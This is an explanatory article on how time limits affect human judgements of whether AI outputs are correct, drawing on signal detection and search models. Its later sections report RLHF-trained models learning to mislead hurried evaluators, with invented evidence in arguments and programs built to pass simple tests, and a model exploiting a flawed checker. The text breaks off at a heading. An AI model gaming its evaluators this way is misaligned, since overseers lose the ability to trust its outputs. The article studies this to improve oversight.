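# Time Limits in Human Evaluation of AI Outputs and the Reliability of Correctness Judgements

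## What it means to judge an AI output correct

People who build or use AI systems often have to judge whether an output is correct, such as whether a program does what the problem asks, an answer is true, or an argument is sound. They usually decide in seconds or minutes. Developers use these judgements to compare models and, in many cases, to train them, so it matters how often hurried judgements are wrong and whether the errors are mostly accepting incorrect outputs or rejecting correct ones.

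In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge whether programs written by a language model were correct (RLHF is a way of training models on human ratings). In one of the programming problems, a shopper wants to learn several algorithms, and each book in a shop has a price and raises his understanding of each algorithm by a known amount. The program must find the least he can spend to bring his understanding of every algorithm up to a target level, or report that no purchase will do it. The person judging the program can read it and run it on inputs they make up, and has ten minutes to decide whether it is right.

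Suppose the program keeps buying whichever book adds the most understanding per yen until the shopper reaches his target. It gives the right answer when the person tests a shop with one adequate book, and again when they test a shop where even buying everything would fall short. But it fails when there is one algorithm to learn, a target of 10 points and two books, one adding 9 points for 600 yen and the other adding 10 points for 700. It buys the 600-yen book, ends up a point short, buys the other as well and reports 1,300 yen, when the 700-yen book alone would have been enough. The person's verdict depends on whether they think of a case like that before the ten minutes run out.

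The person here is the *evaluator*. The *gold label* is the reference verdict on the program, which researchers use to score the evaluator's verdict. The ten minutes are the *time limit*, the most time the evaluator may spend on one judgement. *Time spent* can be much less, since someone who sees an obvious crash in the third line may finish in forty seconds. A *binding limit* is one that many evaluators reach or nearly reach, so it changes what they do. Raising a limit that nobody comes near will change nothing. The programming evaluators in Wen and colleagues spent between 540 and 558 of their 600 seconds on average, so few could have finished much earlier.

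Published time limits range from under a minute to about an hour. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) used one of the shortest, 45 seconds per question.

### Two ways of being wrong

An evaluator who accepts a wrong output has made a *false positive*, and one who rejects a correct output has made a *false negative*. The *evaluation error rate* is the share of all judgements that disagree with the gold label. Because it combines both kinds of error, it does not show how many of each an evaluator made. In this invented example, Ada and Ben each judge the same 100 programs, of which 60 are correct and 40 are wrong.

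| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs accepted | 56 | 44 |
| Correct programs rejected (false negatives) | 4 | 16 |
| Wrong programs accepted (false positives) | 16 | 4 |
| Wrong programs rejected | 24 | 36 |
| Evaluation error rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate (share of wrong programs accepted) | 40% | 10% |
| False negative rate (share of correct programs rejected) | 7% | 27% |

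Ada and Ben each misjudge 20 of the 100 programs, but Ada accepts four times as many incorrect ones. Anyone who has to run the accepted programs will also want to know what fraction of them are incorrect, which the table leaves out. It is 22% for Ada (16 of 72) and 8% for Ben (4 of 48).

The error rate also moves with the mix of outputs, even when the evaluator stays the same. If *w* is the share of outputs that are wrong, then

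error rate = *w* × false positive rate + (1 − *w*) × false negative rate.

If the model improves until only 10 programs in 100 are wrong, and Ada and Ben keep the same habits, Ada's error rate drops to 10% and Ben's rises to 25%. Someone who accepted every program without reading it would have the same error rate as Ada. So error rates from two experiments with different shares of wrong outputs are not directly comparable, and an error rate alone is weak evidence that anyone checked the outputs.

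Ada's pattern is plausible. *EduPanel* (2026) had human experts check an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, some with planted errors. The experts flagged only 44% of the planted errors, and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct assessments. AI judges can show the same pattern. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared a language model's verdicts on whether AI agents had done their tasks correctly with human labels. The model passed 39.9% of the attempts that people had marked as failures, and failed 1.8% of those that people had marked as successes. A rejection from such a checker is good evidence that the output is wrong, but an acceptance is much weaker evidence that it is right. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes treating accepted outputs as unlabelled candidates that nobody has yet refuted.

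### Judging, preferring and producing

Judging correctness is easy to confuse with stating a preference, partly because the two tasks look similar on screen. The question of who is president of the United States has a gold label in the sense used here, but the question of which of two poems about a goldfish is better does not. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that the answer people choose in a comparison is often not correct, only better than the alternative, and that both may be wrong. Someone choosing between two faulty bookshop programs, for example, could reasonably prefer the tidier one.

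People can also form preferences very quickly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people compared pairs of video clips of simulated robots and video games, each a second or two long, and took 3 to 5 seconds on average to say which they preferred. That may be plenty of time to see which robot moves better, but we can infer almost nothing from it about how long a person needs to find out whether a program handles every input.

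Judging an answer also differs from producing one. Rejecting an answer as incorrect can be much easier than producing a correct one, but accepting an answer with confidence can be nearly as hard. This only partly supports the usual intuition, given by Lambert, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Christiano and colleagues similarly designed their method partly for tasks where people can recognise the behaviour they want but cannot demonstrate it. In the bookshop example, one failing input is enough to reject the program, and the evaluator may find one by luck. Accepting the program with confidence means ruling out all such inputs, which comes close to solving the problem. The evaluator might, for example, write a slow program that tries every set of books and check whether the two programs ever disagree. When a question has only two possible answers,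 judging and answering are almost the same task, because an evaluator who decides that the model's "A" is wrong has thereby answered "B".

### Accuracy and consistency

Researchers who have no gold label sometimes report how well evaluators agree with each other. This measures consistency, not accuracy, which is agreement with the gold label. A group can be consistent without being accurate. If five evaluators test only the shop with one adequate book and the shop with none, all five will agree that the faulty program is correct.

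In the programming task of Wen and colleagues, evaluators' verdicts correlated 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with the gold label (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). If the evaluators had erred independently, the correlation between two of them should have been about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. The higher observed correlation suggests that they tended to make the same mistakes on the same programs. Adding evaluators, whether human or AI, helps less when they share mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers, cites a finding that nine leading AI judges carry about as much information as two independent votes.

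Pang and colleagues measured agreement between readers separately from agreement with the gold label. Readers with no time limit had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then recruited new readers for a sample of the questions, and their majority vote matched the gold label 93.5% of the time.

### Where gold labels come from

For programs, the gold label usually comes from a full set of *unit tests*, each an input with its expected output. A program counts as correct if it passes all of them. The problems in Wen and colleagues have an average of 34 tests each. People wrote these tests without a time limit.

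A program can pass every test and still be wrong. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) took 50 problems from APPS, the collection also used in the ten-minute study, manually checked one program per problem that had passed all the tests, and found that 60% were wrong. That figure overstates the problem in ordinary use, because the programs were selected from as many as 10,000 attempts per problem by a small model, and with that many attempts some wrong programs pass by chance, but it does show that weak tests can miss many wrong programs. When the same researchers raised the number of tests in their own collection from about 12 to about 204 per problem, and dropped problems whose tests were still too weak, the share of wrong programs among those that passed fell from 62% to 4%. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) used an AI agent to search for inputs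 that expose wrong programs that pass existing tests.

Tests can also reject correct programs. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken. Some tests required details missing from the instructions and so rejected working code, while others checked so little that incomplete code passed. Five experienced engineers reviewed each suspect task, which gives some idea of how much work it takes to check a gold label.

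When no test can settle whether an output is correct, researchers rely on people who have no time limit. Pang and colleagues took the majority vote of several such readers and the question's writer, and threw out questions that most readers found ambiguous or unanswerable. Readers took 50 to 60 minutes to read one article and answer its 20 questions. The lack of a limit matters because a rushed reference verdict can be unreliable in the same way as the judgements it is used to check. Ríos (2025) reports that expert reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions for testing AI models, were told to spend no more than five minutes on each rationale. The research organisation FutureHouse audited 321 of the exam's chemistry and biology questions and found that published literature directly contradicted around 30% of the official answers. A later check by Scale AI, which helped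 to build the exam, put the error rate at 18%.

Machine checks are the strictest way to judge correctness. Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, includes a small program that verifies every step and rejects a false one, however persuasive the surrounding prose. Gupta and Joshi note that this check shows only that the proof establishes the formal statement, and that a person still has to make sure the formal statement means the same as the original problem.

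People still rely on verdicts made in minutes, mostly because of cost. Ten thousand judgements take about 1,700 hours of work at ten minutes each, and 10,000 hours at an hour each. Wen and colleagues call untimed expert evaluation too expensive for large-scale training or testing. Most of what AI systems produce also has no test suite or answer key, so people have to judge it. Experimenters therefore pick tasks that do have a gold label, impose a time limit, and use the result to estimate how far to trust hurried verdicts on tasks that don't.

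### When the judgements train the model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their ratings, score highly. In the standard recipe that Lambert describes, developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. They collect people's preferences between its answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Then they adjust the language model over many rounds of generating and scoring answers, so that its answers score higher. Developers use a reward model because people are too slow to score every attempt. Christiano and colleagues, whose paper set the modern pattern, needed human feedback on less than 1% of what their system did. RLHF is now one of several training stages, and for mathematics and code developers also use rewards that a program computes, for example by running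 tests.

If people's judgements are used only to measure a model, a false positive makes the score too high but does no other harm. Ada would report 72 correct programs when there are 60, and anyone who knew her two error rates could calculate the right figure. False positives do more harm in training, which reinforces the outputs people accept. If people accept a certain kind of wrong output, the model will produce more of it. A false negative does not encourage wrong outputs in this way, because the model can usually earn its reward with another correct output.

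Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this with arithmetic problems and an automatic checker whose only errors were ones they had planted. When the checker rejected correct answers in one common format, the model dropped the format and ended up about as good as with a clean checker, but took longer. When the checker accepted answers that were close but wrong, nearly all wrong answers were passing by about the fiftieth training step, and learning stalled. When it accepted anything containing the word "python", the model began writing Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with the clean checker. The false positive rate at the start of training did not predict how much the errors would harm training.

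False positives are dangerous in training when the model can reproduce what causes them. When errors are random, false positives are not clearly worse than false negatives. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) made a checker err at random, leaving no pattern for the model to learn. The best score in training was 0.896 with 50% false negatives and 5% false positives, and 0.878 with the rates reversed. Differences this small, mostly from single runs, don't show that either error is generally worse.

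These experiments used automatic checkers, and people might err more randomly, though probably not randomly enough to avoid the problem, given how closely evaluators' verdicts tracked each other in the programming task. Lambert describes a human version of the problem in sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Preference data can reinforce this habit when it gives too much weight to sounding supportive or confident. Training a model on Ben's verdicts would take somewhat longer because he is harsh. The effect of training on Ada's verdicts depends on whether her 16 mistaken acceptances have something in common.

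## How checking time should affect errors in theory

If Ada had an hour for each program instead of ten minutes, she would probably accept fewer than 16 of the 40 wrong ones. How many fewer depends on why she accepted them. She may have run out of time before she reached the fault, or looked at it and thought it was fine, or she may be inclined to accept programs. Psychologists who study fast decisions and engineers who study factory inspectors have built models that separate these causes and predict how much extra time helps with each.

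### Accuracy rises, then levels off

In 1911 the psychologist Henmon asked people which of two lines was longer, sorted their answers by how long each had taken, and found an orderly relation between time and accuracy. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) reviews the century of work that followed. People can answer faster if they accept more mistakes, and researchers have found the same speed-accuracy tradeoff in monkeys, bumblebees and house-hunting ants.

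The usual explanation is that people collect evidence bit by bit and stop when they have enough. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out the mathematics for problems such as deciding whether a batch of goods has too many defects to accept. An inspector tests one item at a time, updates the odds that the batch is bad, and stops when the odds pass a threshold chosen in advance. A stricter threshold means fewer mistakes but more items to test. Psychologists later applied the idea to the mind. Each piece of evidence is noisy, so a few misleading pieces can lead someone with a low threshold to the wrong answer. A higher threshold reduces this risk because the noise has more time to average out. Analyses cited in *The samplr package* attribute the tradeoff between speed and accuracy mainly to this threshold, with people in a hurry settling for less evidence.

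When researchers impose several time limits and plot accuracy against time, they usually get a curve that stays at chance for a while, climbs steeply and then flattens. *The structure-sensitivity of memory access*, a study of how people judge whether Mandarin sentences are acceptable, uses the standard formula:

*d′*(*t*) = *λ*(1 − exp(−*β*(*t* − *δ*))) for *t* > *δ*, and 0 before that.

Here *d′* ("d-prime") measures how well a person tells acceptable from unacceptable, with 0 meaning guessing. The intercept *δ* is the time before which the person can only guess. The rate *β* is how quickly *d′* rises after that, and the asymptote *λ* is the level it would reach with unlimited time. At time *δ* + 1/*β*, *d′* is about 63% of *λ*.

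Suppose an evaluator needs a minute to understand the problem (*δ* = 1) and has a rate of 0.25 per minute and an asymptote of 2. If half the programs are wrong and she has no bias towards accepting or rejecting them, she gets 50% of verdicts right at one minute, 74% at five, 81% at ten and 84% at twenty. More time will not take her past 84%. Some versions of the curve have no such ceiling. *Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure* fits one in which the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.5 to 1. That may be reasonable for a simple visual task with limits of 0.7 to 4.2 seconds, but it would be a strong assumption for judging programs.

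An experiment with a single time limit gives only one point on the curve, and people can reach the same point for different reasons. In a study by Heitz and a colleague, people with good and poor working memory named the middle letter in a row of five, under deadlines from 200 to 700 milliseconds. Both groups were near chance when they answered fastest, and they seemed equally accurate given enough time, but in between, the group with poor working memory improved more slowly. With one deadline in the middle of that range, the researchers could not have told whether that group was slower or less able. Heitz says that describing the curve takes at least three deadlines, and five to eight are common. He also warns that very short deadlines make people guess and very long ones have little or no effect.

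Most of these experiments involve decisions that take about a second or less, whereas judging a program takes minutes of reading, planning and testing. The general shape of the error-time curve probably still applies, because it only requires that useful evidence arrives over time and eventually runs out. The parameter values do not carry over, so researchers have to measure the curves for realistic judgements separately. In *Time-Limits and Summaries for Faster Relevance Assessing* (2019), for instance, a limit as short as 15 seconds did not significantly harm judgements of whether documents were relevant.

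### Ability and readiness to accept

In signal detection theory, how well someone can tell right from wrong is separate from how readily they say "right". Suppose an evaluator forms an impression of how sound each program looks. Correct programs look sounder on average than incorrect ones, but the two groups overlap. The evaluator accepts any program that looks sounder than some cut-off, the *criterion*. Sensitivity, or *d′*, is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations.

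Researchers can calculate both from two observed rates. If *A* is the share of correct programs accepted, *B* is the false positive rate, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

*d′* = *z*(*A*) − *z*(*B*), and criterion = −½(*z*(*A*) + *z*(*B*)).

Ada's rates (93% and 40%) give a *d′* of 1.75 and a criterion of −0.62, and Ben's (73% and 10%) give 1.90 and +0.33. So they are almost equally good at telling the programs apart, and differ mainly in that Ada accepts more readily. If that is her main problem, more time might not help her much. Changing what she gains or loses by each verdict might help more, since people move their criterion when the payoffs change, as *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* notes.

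A shorter time limit could change either quantity. People who watch for rare events catch fewer of them as time goes on. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) points out that they may just have become more reluctant to report anything, although researchers have often attributed the decline to failing attention. Similarly, if a shorter limit makes evaluators accept more wrong programs and also reject more correct ones, they have become worse at telling the two apart. If they accept more wrong programs but reject fewer correct ones, they may only have become more willing to accept programs. This test fails when evaluators already reject hardly any correct programs, because that rate has no room to fall.

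### Searching for a fault

Signal detection theory treats a verdict as one overall impression, but checking a program is often more like a search. The person testing the bookshop program may learn very little for six minutes, then think of the book that leaves the shopper one point short, which settles the verdict.

Suppose a wrong program has one fault, and that in any short stretch of time Δ*t* the evaluator has a chance *r*Δ*t* of finding it, however long they have already looked. The chance of not finding it in one stretch is 1 − *r*Δ*t*. The chance of not finding it in any of the *t*/Δ*t* stretches is (1 − *r*Δ*t*) raised to the power *t*/Δ*t*. As the stretches get shorter, this approaches

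chance of missing the fault = exp(−*rt*).

If *r* is 0.2 per minute, the evaluator takes five minutes on average to find a fault. They miss 55% of faults with three minutes per program and about 14% with ten. They find 18% of the faults in the first minute and only 3% in the tenth. This drop matters when dividing a fixed number of hours between programs and evaluators.

Finding a fault settles the question, but finding none is only evidence. If *w* is the share of programs that are wrong, Bayes' rule gives

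chance the program is correct, given no fault found = (1 − *w*) / ((1 − *w*) + *w* × exp(−*rt*)).

If half the programs are wrong, a program has about a 65% chance of being correct when three minutes of checking have found no error, and about an 88% chance after ten minutes. Reaching 99% takes 23 minutes. These chances depend heavily on the share of programs that are wrong to begin with. If nine in ten are wrong, a program still has only a 45% chance of being correct when ten minutes of checking have found no error.

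The exponential formula assumes that the evaluator searches without memory and may check the same place twice. *A Search Model for Imperfectly Detected Targets*, written for people scanning a workstation display, treats this as one extreme and an exhaustive search as the other. An evaluator who worked through the program once from top to bottom in ten minutes, and recognised the fault on reaching it, would also take five minutes on average to find it. However, they would miss 70% of faults at three minutes and none at ten. Each minute would find the same share of faults, so stopping them halfway would leave many more faults undetected than the exponential formula predicts.

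Real inspectors seem to be closer to the memoryless extreme. In *Two-component model of security inspection*, Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger fitted an exponential search model to data from 416 airport screeners, who each judged 40 X-ray images of bags, half containing a bomb. The model fitted well (average *r*² about 0.8). Its curve rises as the screener searches, and the level it reaches reflects the decision about what the screener has found. Screeners who missed a bomb took about as long as those who correctly cleared a bag, as expected if many misses are searches that ended too soon. The good fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because many smoothly rising curves would fit such data, and the researchers used the spread of the screeners' answer times instead of giving them different limits.

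### Faults the evaluator would not recognise

So far every fault is one the evaluator would find eventually. Suppose instead that there is a share *u* of faults that this evaluator would never recognise. Then

chance of missing a fault = *u* + (1 − *u*) × exp(−*rt*).

The table compares *u* = 0 with *u* = 0.3, again with *r* = 0.2 and half the programs wrong.

| Minutes per program | Faults missed, *u* = 0 | Chance a surviving program is correct | Faults missed, *u* = 0.3 | Chance a surviving program is correct |
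|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 55% | 87% | 53% |
| 3 | 55% | 65% | 68% | 59% |
| 10 | 14% | 88% | 39% | 72% |
| 20 | 2% | 98% | 31% | 76% |
| 60 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 30% | 77% |

The two evaluators are hard to tell apart at one minute. At an hour, one is almost infallible, while the other still misses 30% of faults and can never be more than 77% sure that a program passing the check is correct. An experimenter who tested only short time limits could easily mistake one for the other.

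There is good evidence that people look at faults without recognising them. Smith, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Human Attention During Localization of Memory Bugs in C Programs*, tracked the eyes of 21 programmers as they looked for bugs in three large open-source programs. Each programmer read a description of the symptoms and had up to 30 minutes to find the line responsible, without running the code. About 18% of the answers gave exactly the right place, and 38% were either exact or close. Yet programmers who gave the wrong place had often looked at the right line, at least briefly.

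While searching for one bug, a successful programmer read a faulty line after about seven minutes, then read other code for another eleven minutes before giving that line as the answer. Another programmer looked at faulty lines in the same code, but less often and for less time, and answered wrongly. Programmers went back to code more in successful attempts, where 59% of the pauses in their eye movements fell on a piece of code they looked at more than once, compared with 51% in unsuccessful attempts. The total number of pauses did not differ significantly between successful and unsuccessful attempts.

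This supports putting recognition failure into the model, but it doesn't show that *u* is fixed. Successful programmers often stayed longer on the faulty line or came back to it, so recognition may take time, and programmers might have recognised some of the missed bugs with another half hour. Or the successful programmers may have gone back because they already suspected the line. It is also unclear whether people judging AI programs would fail to recognise bugs more or less often. Smith and colleagues' participants knew there was a bug and roughly what it did, which should have made it easier to recognise. But they couldn't run the code, and a failing test can expose a fault that looks harmless in the code.

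*A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes early eye-tracking work in which researchers sorted the errors radiologists made when looking for lung nodules. In about 30% of the errors, the radiologist never looked at the nodule. In 25% they looked at it for less than 600 milliseconds, and in 45% they looked for longer and still got it wrong. Most of the errors therefore came after the radiologist had looked at the right place. The 600-millisecond cutoff between the last two groups is somewhat arbitrary, since some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others.

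Experimenters can estimate *u* by showing people the same thing twice. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, asked people to find a letter T among Ls and repeated every display later in the session. If people miss targets only by chance, the share they miss both times should equal the product of the two miss rates, and it should be higher if there are some targets they can't find at all. Misses were almost entirely due to chance when the letters were clear, but were a mixture of chance and unfindable targets when the letters were faint and the background noisy. An evaluator with *u* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.2 who judged each program twice, for ten minutes each time, would miss 39% of faults each time and about 31% both times, compared with the 16% expected from chance alone. This method is harder to use with programs because people remember a program much better than a screen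 of letters.

Evaluators may miss some unfindable faults because they never look in the right place, rather than because they fail to recognise the fault. In a follow-up eye-tracking study, Li, Wolfe and Hulleman (2025) drew a box around every letter, and people missed fewer of the faintest targets, mainly because they looked at places they had been skipping. Similarly, an evaluator who never thinks of testing an empty list will miss a fault that only appears there, however long they have. A short checklist might fix that, but an evaluator who runs the test and thinks the wrong answer is right needs a different kind of help.

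A nearly flat curve also does not prove that there is a floor. Faults differ in difficulty, and *What probability distribution describes search?* (2019) notes that the single exponential is a customary assumption that holds only in some conditions. Suppose half the faults have *r* = 0.35 and the other half *r* = 0.05, so that the average is still 0.2. Evaluators then miss 32% of them at ten minutes, close to the 39% with a true floor. But the miss rate falls to 11% at thirty minutes because evaluators are still slowly finding the hard faults. A study would need much longer time limits to tell whether evaluators find the remaining faults slowly or cannot find them at all.

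### The time it takes to read

A person cannot check text they have not had time to read. Brysbaert (2024) pooled 190 studies in *How many words do we read per minute?* and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute and fiction at 260. Most adults read fiction at between 200 and 320 words a minute, so a 5,000-word story takes most of them between 16 and 25 minutes, and about 20 minutes at the average speed.

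An older estimate that Brysbaert cites puts skimming at 450 words a minute and scanning for particular words at 650, which would cut the reading time for the story to 11 and 8 minutes respectively. Rayner, Schotter and colleagues (2016), in *So Much to Read, So Little Time*, put skimming at up to two to four times ordinary speed, with lower comprehension. Above 1,000 words a minute, which would mean reading the story in under five minutes, readers miss much of the text's meaning.

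A limit shorter than this changes the task. Pang and colleagues allowed 45 seconds per question, 40 with the article and 5 more to choose an answer. At ordinary speed, a person can read about 170 words in 40 seconds, and the articles could run to thousands. Participants could only skim or search for keywords, though most still got about half the questions right. These methods work when the answer is in one sentence that shares a word with the question, but not for a question such as whether a character's motives change over the story. Someone judging an AI's answer to that question after 40 seconds has to rely mostly on how plausible it sounds.

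Reading time lengthens the standard curve's intercept *δ* for any judgement that depends on the whole text. Code is slower to read than prose. The programmers in Smith and colleagues' study spent an average of 20 minutes on each bug, including time on the bug report, and looked at about 170 different lines of code, many of them more than once. With a three-minute limit for a 300-line program, most evaluators would have to rely on a few test runs and on whether the code looks tidy.

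### What the models leave out

People plan around a limit they know in advance, so *r* is not a constant. With three minutes, a sensible evaluator of the bookshop program tries a few small shops by hand. With thirty, they might spend fifteen writing a slow but reliable program to compare it with, find nothing in that time, and then expose almost any fault within seconds. After three minutes, this person would have found fewer faults than someone who had only three minutes. Researchers therefore have to impose a three-minute limit to learn its effect, rather than look at what people with thirty minutes had found by then. The distinction seems to matter less in quick laboratory tasks. Heitz describes an experiment in which known deadlines and surprise signals to answer gave similar curves, although people did somewhat worse with the surprise signals.

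The models also leave out fatigue. Skinner and Giesbrecht describe a task in which people watch a stream of images and respond when one stays on the screen slightly too long, and their performance drops within three minutes. Checking code is less monotonous. When Smith and colleagues interrupted their programmers every five minutes to ask what they had been thinking about, the programmers said they had been focused on the task 91% of the time. But they were earning 100 dollars an hour and worked for two hours at most, and someone on their fortieth program of the day may be less focused.

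The *t* in the formulas is the time evaluators spend, which can be less than the limit because they can stop early. Heitz reports that people tend to settle on the speed that earns them the most per unit of time, even if that means many wrong answers. Paying evaluators by the item therefore gives them a reason to stop long before the limit. Time spent can also be a misleading measure of care, because people spend longer on what they find hard. Plotting accuracy against time spent can therefore make longer checking appear to reduce accuracy. In Smith and colleagues' study, the easiest bug took 11 minutes on average and almost everyone located it, while one of the hardest took 21 minutes and few came close.

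Finally, *r* and *u* depend on the faults as well as the evaluator, and training can change the faults. In the mixture above, half the faults are easy to find and half are hard, but about 95% of the wrong programs that pass ten minutes of checking have hard faults. If developers reward a model for accepted programs, and the next version has faults in the proportions found among those wrongly accepted programs, evaluators with the same ten minutes and the same skill will miss 58% of faults instead of 32%. Airport screeners face a similar problem because smugglers try to hide bombs, while factory inspectors look for defects that nobody has tried to hide.

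## The experiment with ten minutes per program and three per answer

If training rewards whatever hurried evaluators accept, the mistakes a model still makes should become harder for them to catch. Wen and colleagues tested this by having people judge outputs from the same language models before and after RLHF. The evaluators accepted many more of the wrong outputs from the RLHF-trained models, which had hardly improved at the tasks. Other researchers have since found serious flaws in how the team trained its models. Those flaws weaken the experiment's conclusions about RLHF, but most of its conclusions about evaluators still hold.

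### How the experiment worked

The experiment had two tasks. The first used questions about passages from QuALITY, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). QuALITY offers four answers to each question, and the researchers kept the correct one and the most popular wrong one. A model chose between these two and wrote an argument for its choice. The evaluator saw the passage, the question, both answers and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, a model wrote a Python program for a problem from APPS, and the evaluator had ten minutes to test and judge it, as in the bookshop example. Both time limits followed earlier studies.

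The team did three training runs with different rewards. Two were on the questions and started from the same seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. In one, the reward model imitated verdicts on answers and arguments that Khan and colleagues had collected from people who had no time limit. In the other, it imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two AI systems' replies to their own prompts.

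The third run was on programs, where there were too few human verdicts to train a reward model. The researchers therefore ran a pilot to see how their evaluators worked. On average, the evaluators wrote 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The researchers then rewarded any program that passed the two simplest APPS tests for its problem, counting a test as simple if many of the original model's programs passed it. This reward imitated a hurried evaluator fairly well. Its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation of those verdicts with each other.

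The researchers hired 45 people through the freelancing website Upwork to judge answers, and 20 people, mainly engineering and computer science students, to judge programs. Each person made ten practice judgements, and the researchers then dismissed those who were careless, agreed blindly with the model or seemed to be submitting text from ChatGPT. That left 35 evaluators for the questions and 10 for the programs. An unscreened group would probably have accepted even more wrong outputs.

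For each task, the team sampled 250 questions or problems, and evaluators judged outputs from before and after training. Both outputs were right in 100 of these, both were wrong in another 100, and one was right and the other wrong in the remaining 50. The researchers reweighted the results to match the models' actual mix of right and wrong outputs. No evaluator saw the same question twice or knew which model an output came from.

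Evaluators stated their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Only answers above 50% counted as accepting the output, so 50%, or "unsure", counted as a rejection. An evaluator who was unsure about a wrong program was therefore scored as judging it correctly. Part of any rise in false positives could come from evaluators moving from "unsure" to 75%.

The pay scheme also affected how confident people claimed to be. On the questions, a right verdict earned $3 and a wrong one $1.50. On the programs, evaluators who claimed to be certain earned $9 if they were right and $1 if they were wrong, those who claimed 75% confidence earned $4 or $2, and those who answered "unsure" earned $2. Someone who thought their verdict was 60% likely to be right could therefore expect $5.80 from claiming certainty, $3.20 from claiming 75% and $2 from answering "unsure". Claiming certainty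 paid best even for a random guess with a 50% chance of being right. The researchers wanted to discourage "unsure", and they warn against reading the confidence figures as probabilities.

### More acceptances, nearly all of them mistaken

| | Questions, reward from verdicts | Questions, reward from preferences | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
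| False positive rate after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Evaluation error rate before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Evaluation error rate after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Rise in share of outputs accepted (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |

The false positive rates cover only questions and problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so each comparison is between two wrong outputs for the same question or problem. A coin toss would give an error rate of 50% on the questions. The evaluators' error rate was only slightly lower than that for the model's answers from before training, and in one run it was higher than 50% for the answers from after training.

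Both question runs started from the same model, so the gap between 41.0% and 46.7% gives a rough idea of how much these rates vary with the particular questions and evaluators. The rises of about 24 points are much larger than that gap. The rise for programs is less certain. Nine of the ten evaluators made more errors after training, but the p-value was 0.049, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05. If each false positive rate comes from about 100 wrong programs judged once each, as the sampling suggests, the true rise could plausibly be about 5 to 32 points.

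The totals suggest that evaluators' sensitivity, in the terms of signal detection theory, fell. They became worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones, not just readier to accept anything. Accepting one more program always raises the approval rate, but it raises the error rate if the program is wrong and lowers it if the program is correct. On the programs, approval rose by 14.3 points and the error rate by 14.4, while the share of correct programs barely changed, so nearly all the extra acceptances must have gone to wrong programs. In the first question run, the error rate rose by 15.6 points and approval by only 6.0, which means that evaluators also rejected more of the correct answers.

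As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on the gold labels, and evaluators judged the outputs for 160 of the 250 questions in each task. These models got better at the tasks, and the false positive rate rose much less. The time limits were the same, so the kind of training made a large difference. On the question-answering task, though, some of that difference comes from the scoring. This training didn't reward good arguments, so the arguments were generally unconvincing and made evaluators more likely to answer "unsure", which counts as a rejection. On the programming task, evaluators became more confident and their confidence matched their accuracy better, which is stronger evidence that they could tell good programs from bad.

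### How the limits shaped checking

Three minutes is not enough to read one of the passages. At the average speed for fiction, a person reads about 780 words in that time, less than a quarter of a typical passage, and the evaluators also needed time for the question and the argument. On average they used the full three minutes, both before and after training. They had to rely on the argument and whatever parts of the passage they managed to find.

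The original model's arguments often had flaws that were easy to spot. In one, the model began by defending the answer it had chosen and ended by supporting the other. An evaluator can notice that contradiction without looking at the passage. After training, the arguments were more consistent and had more convincing evidence, some of it invented.

Real evidence could also mislead people. One question was whether the Belphins, characters in a science fiction story, are robots or aliens. They are robots, but the trained model answered that they are aliens and quoted a line in which they talk of coming from beyond the stars. The evaluator accepted this answer. Looking up the quotation in the story would only have made the evaluator more confident in it. The evaluator needed to read enough of the rest of the story to learn that the line was misleading, which takes much longer.

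Another evaluator accepted a wrong answer about open-access journals with 75% confidence, and commented that they would need definitions of two terms the argument relied on to be certain. More time would probably have helped here, since the evaluator knew what was missing and only had to look it up.

After the model was trained, evaluators' average time on the programs rose only from 540 to 558 of the 600 seconds allowed, but they spent it differently. The original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, and some had a fault visible in the code. Evaluators often began by looking for lines that would crash on unusual input, such as one that reads past the end of a list, and the original model's programs had many of these. After training, such lines were rarer, and the wrong programs had fewer helper functions (short, named pieces of code that a reader can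 check separately) and more complicated branching. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on writing tests, which the trained model's programs often passed.

### A wrong program that passed four tests

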